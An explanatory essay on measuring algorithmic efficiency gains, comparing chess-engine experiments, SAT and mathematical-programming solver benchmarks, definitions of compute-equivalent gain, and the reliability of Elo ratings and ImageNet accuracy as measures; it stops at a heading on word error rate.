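# Measuring algorithmic efficiency gains in image and speech recognition, and why it is harder than in chess

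## What an algorithmic efficiency gain is, and how the question arose

Computer programs get better at a task either by running on faster machines or by using new methods that need less computing to do the same job. The second kind of improvement is an algorithmic efficiency gain, and its size is the factor by which the newer method cuts the computing needed for the same performance. For example, a program that recognises photographs as accurately as its predecessor with a tenth of the arithmetic has a gain of ten.

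Chess is convenient for measuring such gains because programs from different decades can play each other on one computer. The results convert into Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. In August 2020 a writer using the name hippke made such a comparison in *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. hippke put the gap between a modern chess program and older ones at a factor of 100 to 1,000, and asked whether voice and image recognition would show a gap of the same size. hippke did not try to answer, and warned that most problems are harder than chess to measure and benchmark. hippke added that many of them will show diminishing returns or hit a ceiling because of limited memory and waiting time. For example, an Atari could not run a self-driving car, however good the software.

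The question arose partly from a dispute over what drives progress in AI. The post cites *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, for the view that growth in computing has contributed orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less. A factor of 100 from chess software is hard to reconcile with that view. Three months before the post, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) had also reported a 44-fold gain in image recognition over seven years. That figure can't be compared directly with the 100- to 1,000-fold gain in chess, because the two studies counted different kinds of computing.

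### Overhang

hippke calls the chess gap a "hardware overhang": enough computing is available, but the algorithms are suboptimal. In the closing question the same gap becomes a "software overhang". The phrases sound like opposites, yet both refer to the unused capacity of existing hardware that better software could exploit. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a glossary entry, supplies a third name for it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) has a slightly different emphasis. There the term describes a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone writes the software, so that the first such system soon has a great deal of company. The chess post shares this concern, since a system that is expensive to build and cheap to run could spread across many slow machines.

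Comparing old and new programs measures a past overhang, meaning how much the machines of the 1990s could have done with software that nobody had yet written. hippke infers from this that future algorithms will probably make better use of today's hardware by a similar two to three orders of magnitude. One reader of *Measuring hardware overhang* objected in the comments that this does not follow. Adding whole numbers never had an overhang, because the first method a sensible person would think of is already close to the best possible one, and the same may now be true of the methods used in chess. The objection seems logically right to me, though a long record of past gains is still some evidence about future ones.

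### How a recognition model works

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. A modern image classifier is a neural network, which passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a layer slides small filters across the picture. Early filters typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. The last layer produces a score for every possible label, and the label with the highest score is the model's top prediction.

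The number of parameters in a network and the number of operations it performs per image are separate quantities. A filter three pixels wide and three high, covering three colours, has 27 parameters. On a picture 224 pixels square, the network applies those 27 numbers at about 50,000 positions, which takes roughly 1.35 million multiplications. Parameters take up memory and operations take time, so a network can fit in an old machine's memory and still run too slowly to be useful.

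Speech recognition uses much the same arithmetic. Software cuts the recording into overlapping slices, typically about 25 milliseconds long, and measures the energy in each slice at different frequencies. The result is again a grid, with time along one side and frequency along the other. From this grid the network calculates probabilities for speech sounds, letters or pieces of words. A search procedure then assembles the most probable transcript, often using a second model that estimates which word sequences are likely. The natural unit for the computation needed to run the system is operations per second of audio.

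The parameters start out random, and a training program adjusts them using training data, such as photographs with correct labels or recordings with correct transcripts. The program runs an example through the network, measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to it, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through all the training data is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

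### Training compute and inference compute

A recognition model therefore has two computing costs. Training compute is the number of operations that go into creating it, and inference compute is the number it uses each time it runs. The usual unit for both is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Hernandez and Brown calculate the first cost for image models as a product:

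training compute = FLOP per training image × images per epoch × number of epochs

Suppose a network needs 1 billion FLOP to classify a photograph. Training on one photograph takes about three times as much computation, since the backward pass takes roughly twice the work of the forward pass. With a million photographs and 90 epochs, training takes 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP, as much as classifying 270 million photographs. A better method could lower that total by learning from fewer passes through the data or by doing less arithmetic on each image, but only the second saving reduces the computation needed to run the finished model.

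A conventional chess engine such as Stockfish 8, the program in hippke's experiment, has almost no training compute in this sense. Programmers wrote its rules for judging a position, and nearly all the computing goes into searching possible continuations during a game. The programmers also play large numbers of test games to tune new versions, which is training of a sort, but the chess comparison doesn't count that compute. The factor of 100 to 1,000 is therefore a gain in inference compute, while the 44-fold gain in image recognition is a gain in training compute.

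Whether to measure the compute used for training or for inference depends on the purpose. Hernandez and Brown concentrated on training because they were more interested in what systems can be produced than in what those systems cost to run. In its summary of their study, OpenAI notes that inference dominates the total cost of successful deployed systems, because a system is trained once but runs inference with every use. Inference is the more direct measure of an overhang on existing machines, at least if someone else has already done the training.

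Saving compute in training can also mean using more of it at inference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as connecting it to a search engine or having it generate many answers and choose one. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the additional training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run. Some techniques required no extra compute at inference, while others multiplied inference compute by 100.

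### Less computing, or better results

A research group that finds a better method can get better results with the same amount of computing, or the same results with less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the first gain the performance effect and the second the access effect, because the second lets more people afford a given result. On a graph with computing on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the performance effect is the vertical distance between the old method's curve and the new one's, and the access effect is the horizontal distance.

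Their graph shows cost in dollars on the horizontal axis, so it also reflects the falling price of hardware. In their example, training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms account for only part of that drop, and isolating their share requires counting operations instead of dollars.

An algorithmic efficiency gain is the horizontal distance, measured in operations. The vertical distance is harder to interpret because it is in the benchmark's own units. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% accuracy to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. Operations mean the same thing at every level of accuracy. But measuring the gain this way requires choosing a target score, and the choice can change the result.

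### The compute-equivalent gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, allow for this by defining the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), where C is the number of operations the old method needs to reach some level of performance. The new method reaches the same level with C/f(C) operations. If f(C) is 4 for every C, for example, the new method always needs a quarter as many operations. The gain is scale-dependent if f(C) varies with C.

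An invented example shows the difference. An old image classifier needs ten times as much computing for each halving of its error rate. Method P also needs ten times as much for each halving, but starts from a smaller amount. Method Q needs only five times as much for each halving. The middle columns give the computing each method needs, in arbitrary units.

| Target error rate | Old method | Method P | Method Q | Gain from P | Gain from Q |
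|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 20% | 100 | 25 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 4 | 8 |

Both methods show a gain of 4 at 10% error, so a study using only that target could not distinguish them. At 5% error, Q is twice as good as P. If the pattern continues, Q is worse than the old method it replaced when it has less than 10 units of computing, which is a drawback for software meant to run on old machines.

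If the old method's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−b), then the gain f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). When the exponents are equal, as for P, the gain is constant. For Q the exponents are about 0.30 and 0.43, so the gain grows as C^0.30 and doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. On a graph with logarithmic scales, P's line is parallel to the old method's and Q's is steeper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction for general measures of AI capability, between progress that only shifts the line, which is scale-invariant, and progress that changes its slope, which may not be.

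When a gain depends on scale, two measures of it that people tend to assume are equal can also differ. Anson Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, asks which is larger: the factor by which old algorithms need more computing to match new ones, or the factor by which new algorithms can reduce computing and still match old ones. With method P and 1,000 units of computing, both factors are 4. With method Q they differ. Q needs only 250 units to match the old method's 10% error, a factor of 4. With the full 1,000 units, Q reaches about 5.5% error, and the old method would need about 7,300 units to match that, a factor of 7.3. Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as the extra computing the unimproved method would need, which is 7.3 here, so figures from different papers are not always interchangeable.

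Sometimes an efficiency gain cannot be calculated. If the old method stops improving at 8% error, no amount of computing will take it to 5%, and Gundlach and colleagues treat f(C) as undefined for such a target.

Many estimates nevertheless assume a constant gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how researchers usually attribute the improvement that growth in training compute does not explain to a single multiplier, much as economists calculate productivity growth from the output growth that labour and capital do not explain. The paper considers that model misspecified because of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues with language models, which learn to predict text. In those experiments, an older network design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much training compute as a newer one, the transformer, to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times as much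 to reach a lower one. Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives this result considerable weight but is wary of relying too heavily on one paper.

In chess too, the size of the algorithmic gain depends on the hardware. In hippke's data, the gap between new and old programs narrows on the slowest machines, those of the 386 era, where no algorithm can do much. A later post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposes answering that question by running old and new engines on each other's hardware.

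## Running old and new programs on the same machines: chess and mathematical solvers

Each position that a chess program examines during its search is called a node. A faster processor examines more nodes in the time allowed, so limiting the number of nodes has much the same effect as using a slower processor. This makes it possible to estimate how a modern program would have played on a 1990s computer without needing a working one.

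hippke's 2020 experiment used this shortcut with Stockfish 8 and had four steps:

1. Stockfish 8 played 10,000 matches against slowed copies of itself and against older engines. hippke slowed the copies by cutting the number of nodes they could search in a game.
2. The results gave an Elo rating for each level of slowness. The older engines served to calibrate the scale.
3. Benchmarks of Stockfish and other engines on old processors let hippke convert node counts into processor speeds, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).
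4. A list of processors gave the approximate year in which each speed was on sale. hippke could then set the rating of Stockfish 8 on a given year's machine beside the rating of that year's top engine.

These are some of the results, with the points lost in the last halving of speed:

| Speed (MIPS) | Elo of Stockfish 8 | Elo lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 139,814 | 3407 | – |
| 69,907 | 3375 | 32 |
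| 4,369 | 3260 | 30 |
| 1,092 | 3181 | 44 |
| 273.1 | 3051 | 74 |
| 68.3 | 2831 | 124 |
| 17.1 | 2470 | 201 |
| 8.5 | 2219 | 251 |
| 4.3 | 1910 | 309 |

At full speed, Stockfish 8 has a rating of 3407. After its computing speed is halved eleven times, to 68.3 MIPS, its rating is still 2831. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, ran at about that speed. The lower rating is within 20 points of the 2850 that hippke takes as the rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost in 1997 to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips. With the software of two decades later, an ordinary PC could have played at about Kasparov's level three years before that match.

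The factor of about 2,000 between those two speeds compares one program with itself, so it does not measure the algorithmic efficiency gain. The gain over older engines varies along the curve. For engines from around the year 2000, it is about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30. This estimate is a reading of the graph that hippke confirmed to a commenter. The factor of 100 to 1,000 describes the gap at its widest.

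hippke put the error in the computing figures at perhaps 20%, and the years can be off by two. The conversion to MIPS is a further source of error. In benchmarks that hippke quoted to another commenter, an AMD Ryzen 1800 searches about 47 nodes per million instructions and a 150 MHz Pentium only about 20. (hippke's comment attaches the two ratios to the wrong processors, but the division comes out this way.) So old machines were slower at chess than their MIPS suggest, and hippke accepted that this shrinks the gap slightly. An error of a factor of two does not matter much when the gap is a factor of a hundred or more.

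### Diminishing returns, and the 2021 rerun

Near the top of the table, doubling the speed adds about 30 points. At the bottom, going from 4.3 to 8.5 MIPS adds 309.

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson, who built the chess computer Belle, found that searching deeper brought diminishing returns. He had Belle play 20-game series against a copy that searched one level deeper, where a level is one move by one player. The three-level version scored only four of the 20 points against the four-level version. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, puts the gain from each extra level at about 200 Elo points for ratings between 1400 and 2000, and at less above 2000. Each extra level took roughly six times as much computing.

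hippke repeated the Stockfish 8 experiment in July 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and this time published the procedure in enough detail for others to copy. The starting point was a public rating list that gives Stockfish 8 a rating of 3302 on an AMD Athlon processor, at 40 moves in 15 minutes. That is 22.5 seconds a move, in which the Athlon searches about 17.5 million nodes. hippke played this version against a copy with half the time, then halved again, twelve times in all. The first halving cost 14 points and the last 335. The figures in between jump about (one halving costs 53 points and the next 175), although hippke played up to 1,000 games for some of them.

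The steepness of the curve also depends on the engine. In the rerun, Stockfish 8 gained 28 points when it went from about 2 to 4 million nodes a move. In a similar experiment by others, Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, gained 79 points from the same step. hippke pointed out to a reader that Stockfish's developers test each change in thousands of very short games, which gives them some incentive to tune the engine for a few million nodes a move, and that nobody optimises for far fewer nodes.

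To estimate the dates, hippke replaced MIPS with search speeds measured on real processors, such as 1,000 nodes a second on a 33 MHz 386 from 1989 and 127,000 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999. With these speeds, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 machine, while PC engines of the time did not reach it until about 2006, a gap of about ten years. hippke recalls the earlier estimate as closer to 15 years, but the 2020 post claimed slightly more than ten.

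The match between speeds and years is the weakest part. The post lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 nodes a second, or about 140,000 nodes a move at 22.5 seconds each. The rerun's table gives Stockfish 8 roughly 2977 points at that node count, well above Kasparov and two years before the date hippke settled on. hippke warns of an error of "a factor of a few" for most years. Adapting Stockfish 8 to the old processors, which nobody had tried, might gain another factor of a few, which would widen the gap.

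In 2020 hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that evaluates positions with a neural network. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half as much computing to reach the same rating. With a larger network, Leela might not have run on such a machine at all. Leela's rating rises slightly faster than Stockfish's as computing increases, and eventually overtakes it.

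### Old engines on new machines

These experiments ran a new engine on old hardware. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wanted to see old engines run on new hardware, and in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* he offered up to $10,000 for a convincing test. He divides progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The third part is hard to isolate because programmers in 1995 designed their engines for the machines of 1995. If one of those engines loses to a new engine on a modern machine, some of the margin reflects real improvement in the new engine, and some reflects only that the new engine suits the machine better.

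His test needs two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter finds how little computing the new engine needs to beat it. The second match runs the new engine on its own hardware to find how much computing the old engine would need to win. If the answers were 1% and 10,000 times, as in Christiano's hypothetical example, the absolute improvement would be a factor of 100, and adaptation to bigger machines would account for another factor of 100. In terms of the compute-equivalent gain f(C), the two matches measure the gain at the old machine's scale and at the new one's.

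The distinction matters for forecasting because Christiano wants to know what a very large investment in software research would achieve, and research alone would not produce gains that depend on bigger computers. He also asked that the comparison use the same amount of memory as the old machine, exclude opening books and endgame tables that large computers had worked out in advance, and include a third engine to check the ratings.

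hippke tried the missing half in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The obvious choice was the 1997 version of Fritz, but Fritz only supports today's standard interface from 2001 onwards. hippke took Rebel 6 instead, another leading engine of the 1990s, and let it play 1,000 games overnight against Stockfish on the same modern machine. Rebel lost every game.

A thousand straight losses can't be turned into a rating. By the usual Elo formula, they suggest a gap of more than about 1,100 points, but they don't show how much more. Slowing Stockfish until the games are even would give a number, but it would measure the same thing as the other match. The remaining option is to play until Rebel gets some draws, and hippke expected ten draws to take about 15 days on the available computer.

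So hippke compared two engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as Stockfish 13. Hardware improved less over the same eight years. A good desktop processor became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, going from 10 million nodes a second to 78 million.

hippke also worked out the split in Elo points, which is less certain. Eight times the computing closed 189 points of the gap between the two versions. The Stockfish team's own tests, which play new versions against old ones, put the whole gap at 631 points, so hardware accounts for 30% of it. The public rating list, which compares many different engines, puts the gap at only 379, and hardware then accounts for 50%.

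Self-play inflates Elo differences, probably because two versions of one program judge positions similarly. The stronger version wins by looking slightly further along the same lines, and that advantage matters less against an unrelated opponent. The 189 points apparently came from games between Stockfish versions too, so 631 seems the fairer total to compare them with. In the 2021 rerun, games between Stockfish 8 and its own slowed copies may likewise have exaggerated the Elo lost with each halving. If so, Stockfish 8 was better on old machines than the rerun suggests, and the ten-year gap is an underestimate.

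The factor of 32 avoids this conversion but has other limits. hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less. Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since version 12, so the factor includes a change of method that Christiano wanted to exclude. It is also an answer to only his second question. Nobody reported how much computing Stockfish 13 needs to match Stockfish 3 on the older machine, so the share due to adaptation is still unknown.

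Memory seems to matter little for conventional engines. They store positions they have already analysed in a hash table, and hippke reports that its size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Endgame tables, which list the correct play for positions with few pieces left, are worth about 50 points, and today's largest take up 140 terabytes. One commenter on Christiano's proposal disagreed and thought the large hash tables in modern engines were a big part of adaptation. Another noted that the neural versions of Stockfish need more memory than a 1997 PC had.

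Jouni (2022), in *Software vs hardware*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, gave a larger but second-hand estimate, relayed from the Stockfish project's chat server. It compares Stockfish 2, from around 2010, with Stockfish 14.1. By this calculation, someone running Stockfish 2 on a top processor of 2010 would wait more than 4,000 times as long for analysis of similar strength, with factors of about 400 from software and 10 from hardware. The figure deserves less weight than hippke's 32 because the thread gives no games or test conditions.

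### SAT solvers

A swap test runs new software on old hardware and old software on new hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran one in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, using real machines from both periods. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can take true and false values that make the formula true. SAT suits this test because solvers have competed on it since the early 1990s, in a file format that is still standard.

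Three modern solvers ran on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 ran on a server from 2019. Every solver ran on the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each problem. For each group, the table shows how many problems at least one solver finished.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Three modern solvers | 124 | 198 |

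Twenty years of software progress and twenty years of hardware progress each add 37 solved problems. Individually, the modern solvers do slightly better, solving an average of 94 problems, against 80 for the old solvers on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware. The counts can't be converted into a speedup factor, though, because they don't show how much longer the unsolved problems would have taken.

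The new machine helps the modern solvers twice as much as the old solvers (74 extra problems against 37), and some of that difference looks like the adaptation Christiano describes. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solves the most problems on the new machine, 195, but only 77 on the old machine, the fewest of the three modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that tuning for modern hardware contributed. Grasp, a solver from 1996, solves 73 problems on the old machine and only three more on the new one, despite two decades of improvement in processor speed.

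The choice of problems affects the result. The oldest public collection, from 1992, was so easy that a modern solver finished nearly every problem in under a second, and some recent competition problems were too large for the Pentium. Fichte and colleagues chose a set in between. Finding and running the old programs was also difficult. The source code of one old solver seems to be lost, and the surviving copy of another, BerkMin, depends on system libraries so old that the team couldn't run it on a modern version of Linux.

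### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies a list of linear constraints, for example how much of each product a factory should make from limited materials. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send out, and this makes the problem much harder. Companies have sold solvers for both since the 1980s, and several versions from around 2001 still run.

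*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from 2000 to 2003 with solvers from 2017 to 2020 on one modern processor. For each problem, it used the fastest old solver and the fastest new one, since a user with a hard problem would want the best program available. On average, the algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs.

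Hardware had become about 20 times faster, which makes the total improvements about 180 and 1,000 times. To measure the hardware gain separately, Koch and colleagues used a routine for network flow problems in CPLEX, a commercial solver, because it takes exactly the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions. On 16 problems, the old version averaged 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III, and both versions averaged 56 seconds on the modern processor. When other work kept the rest of the modern chip busy, the average rose to 121 seconds. The hardware gain could therefore be 20 times or about 10 times, depending on what else the computer was doing.

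The speed-up varied widely between problems. When Koch and colleagues ran old solvers on the Pentium and new solvers on the modern machine, one problem was solved 33 times faster, while another went from 32 hours to under three seconds, a factor of almost 44,000. The factor of 50 also leaves out the most impressive cases, because no ratio can be calculated for problems the old solvers didn't finish. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection within 24 hours. Koch and colleagues point out that an experimenter could produce any speed-up by including more such problems and allowing more time, so they reported them separately. On the other hand, developers have tuned the new solvers on these collections, which exaggerates their progress, and five problems from a 2003 collection remain unsolved.

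Memory sometimes limited which problems could be solved. One linear program with 29 million variables, made public in 2008, needed about 256 GB of memory, which few machines had. The first successful run, in 2009, kept data outside main memory and took 139 days. A modern solver on a machine with ample memory takes 16.5 hours.

Koch and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no leading solver used graphics processors in 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that linear programming now uses them increasingly effectively. This will make it harder to determine from a future swap test how much of the resulting gain comes from the software.

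Robert Bixby, a co-founder of both CPLEX and its rival Gurobi, measured the longest series of this kind by running successive solver versions on the same hardware. Hernandez and Brown report that speed on mixed-integer programs doubled every 13 months over 21 years, the fastest algorithmic progress they knew of in any related field. Later sources report larger total speed-ups. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up between 1991 and 2015, and *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) cites a 3.5-million-fold speed-up between 1990 and 2019. Both figures exclude hardware gains.

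A factor of 50 in about 20 years is a doubling every three and a half years, much slower than a doubling every 13 months. Time limits are one reason for the difference. On Bixby's set of 1,852 problems, runs stopped after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. Suppose a new version solves a problem in one second and the old version would have taken ten days. The true speed-up is 864,000, but the measured speed-up is only 30,000. Hernandez and Brown note that the limit makes old solvers look better than they were, because they reached it more often. The 1991 version of CPLEX finished only 15% of the problems in time, compared with 67% for the 2007 version.

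That can't be the whole explanation, because direct comparisons with a time limit give much smaller numbers. Koch and colleagues cite one by Andrea Lodi, in which CPLEX became about 68 times faster between those same two versions. Doubling every thirteen months would give a factor of nearly 30,000 over the same 16 years. The large totals come from multiplying the speed-ups from one version to the next. If every step used the same problems and counted unfinished runs as taking the full time limit, the product would equal the direct comparison exactly, because geometric means multiply. The most likely reason for the difference is that the problems changed from step to step, for example because each comparison left out those that neither version could finish. Koch and colleagues' 50 is the safer figure for how much faster a given solvable problem became. The cumulative totals also partly reflect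 problems that went from impossible to easy.

Hard problems consistently gained more than easy ones. Between the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX, mixed-integer programs became 12 times faster on average, but those that had taken more than 27 hours became 528 times faster. Grace found the same pattern in SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011. Solving times fell by 9% a year for problems that had initially taken less than a second, and by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. Because these gains are scale-dependent, the average for a collection of problems depends on how many hard ones it contains.

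Progress in linear programming also slowed. Bixby credited algorithms with making solvers about 1,000 times faster between the late 1980s and 2001, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises his later review as placing a gain of that size between 1988 and 1995 alone. Koch and colleagues found that algorithms made solvers 9 times faster over the two decades after 2001.

### Software gains beside hardware gains

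Grace's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collects evidence from SAT, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Overall, she found that algorithmic gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. Chess ratings had risen by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and the evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that rise.

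She calls the chess estimates very noisy, and one episode shows why. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. In 2008 the association moved to faster computers just as a much stronger engine, Rybka 3, took the lead. The top rating jumped, and the list alone can't show how much of the jump came from the hardware and how much from the engine. The average program gained 120 points, which suggests that the hardware contributed about that much.

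The later studies allow a rough check on Grace's range. The last column shows the number of doublings due to software divided by the number due to hardware.

| Comparison | Period | Software | Hardware | Ratio in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | about 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Mixed-integer programming | about 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | 32 | 8 | 1.7 |
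| Stockfish 2 to 14.1 | about 2010–2022 | 400 | 10 | 2.6 |

Only linear programming falls inside Grace's range, and the others lie above it. The chess ratios may be high partly because processors improved more slowly in the 2010s than in the decades she studied. Grace also warns of selection effects, because people tend to report on algorithms that improved quickly, and whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than what is not. In her own SAT data, solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year in competitions, but much faster on collections of problems picked afterwards.

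All these comparisons depend on problems that stay fixed. A mixed-integer program from a 2003 collection is the same file today, and a chess engine from 1995 plays by the same rules as its successors. The answers are also easy to check. Anyone can substitute a SAT solver's values into the formula to see whether they make it true, or test whether a proposed production plan meets its constraints, and a game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

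The old programs must also still run, and that is becoming harder. Koch and colleagues found that the limit was about 20 years, and some of their 32-bit programs failed on one of the newer systems. Recognition software shares some of these advantages, since old photographs and recordings do not change either. But Christiano, replying to a commenter, thought it important that researchers have kept a single measure of performance in chess, while in image classification they have moved on to harder and harder tasks.

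## What the scores measure: chess ratings, image accuracy and word error rate

Comparing the computing that two programs need for equal performance requires a way to tell when their performance is equal. For chess programs, that is the Elo rating. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the expected score per game of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

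where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The same formula can be written as

R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

The fraction E / (1 − E) is the odds in A's favour, so every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

The scale can therefore compare engines that have never played each other. Suppose engine A scores 75% against B, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B scores 75% against C. Each lead is worth 191 points, so A should be 382 points above C, with odds of 9 to 1 and a score of 90%. A chain of intermediate engines can connect a program from the 1990s to a current one, even though a direct match would be as uninformative as Rebel's thousand straight losses to Stockfish. The scale also has no fixed top. An engine that scores 75% against the current best gets a rating 191 points higher,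 however strong the current best is. Chess also needs no answer key, because the rules determine who has won.

Elo ratings have flaws too. The formula treats strength as a single number, but an engine can do well against one opponent and badly against another with the same rating. Games between versions of one program also exaggerate the gap between them. Draws compress the scale near the top. An engine that wins 10 games out of 100 and draws the other 90 scores 55%, which gives it a lead of only 35 points. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, nobody can score more than 50% against a perfect player, so playing strength has a ceiling even though the formula sets no limit on ratings. Testers reduce draws by starting games from unbalanced openings. Humans and engines rarely play each other, so "Kasparov's level" is a less exact target than the level of another engine.

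### Equal steps in accuracy are not equally hard

Accuracy in image recognition is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. It can't go above 100%, so a good model has less room to improve than a bad one. Hernandez and Brown's example of two five-point gains looks like this on different scales:

| | 89% to 94% | 94.99% to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 5 points | 5 points |
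| Error rate | 11% to 6% | 5.01% to 0.01% |
| Errors fall by a factor of | 1.8 | 501 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 0.87 | 8.97 |
| Odds of a correct label | 8.1 to 15.7 | 19.0 to 9,999 |
| Odds rise by a factor of | 1.9 | 527 |
| The same rise in odds, in Elo points | 115 | 1,089 |

On a logarithmic scale, each halving of the error rate counts equally, and the second gain is about ten times as large as the first. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, gives nearly the same result. Elo uses this scale, if each photograph is treated as a game that the model wins or loses. The two measures differ when errors are common. Cutting the error rate from 90% to 45% is one halving, but it multiplies the odds of a right answer by 11.

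Equal steps on either scale are not necessarily equally hard, and the only way to find out is to measure the computing each step needs. A logarithmic scale also magnifies the effect of wrong labels in the test set. A model with 99.99% accuracy makes one mistake in 10,000 images, so one wrong label in 10,000 would double its apparent error rate.

### The labels and photographs in ImageNet

ImageNet's labels are much less reliable than the results of chess games. Its curators collected photographs from web searches and had at least ten paid online workers check each one. In the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, models had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and each photograph had one correct label. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) examines what conclusions the resulting scores can support. It borrows its approach from psychological testing, where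 a score supports a conclusion about a person only if certain conditions hold, for example that the questions cover the ability being tested.

About 20% of the images have several plausible labels, according to an estimate by Shankar and colleagues that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite. A photograph of a desk, for example, may also show a keyboard and a cup. To allow for this, the competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's first five guesses, but that rule has odd results. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks. Another that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the picture also shows a mailbox and a street sign.

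Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested models against new labels from experts, who could give an image more than one label. The models ranked in largely the same order, but the gains from one model to the next were smaller. A likely reason is that newer models had partly learned which of several plausible labels the original procedure tended to pick. If so, some of the measured progress was in predicting the original labels rather than recognising the objects.

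Researchers had also been using the same test images for years, so they had time to adapt their methods to them, deliberately or otherwise. To measure the effect, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They ran well-known older models on it, including AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 competition. The models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the old images, but their ranking did not change.

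The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models. If adaptation to the old test set had caused it, the drop should have grown over the years, or at least not shrunk. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute it to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs were selected. This is reassuring for measurements of progress, but a careful attempt to recreate the test still produced a noticeably harder one.

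Other studies in Freiesleben and Zezulka's review found similar results. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet-trained models on other image-classification tasks, and the models ranked almost exactly as they had on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known learning algorithms from scratch on a different collection, ImageNot, and the gains from one algorithm to the next were similar to those on ImageNet. But slightly corrupting the images can sharply reduce accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which model is better, but poor evidence of how often a model will be wrong on other images.

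### Word error rate and its human references

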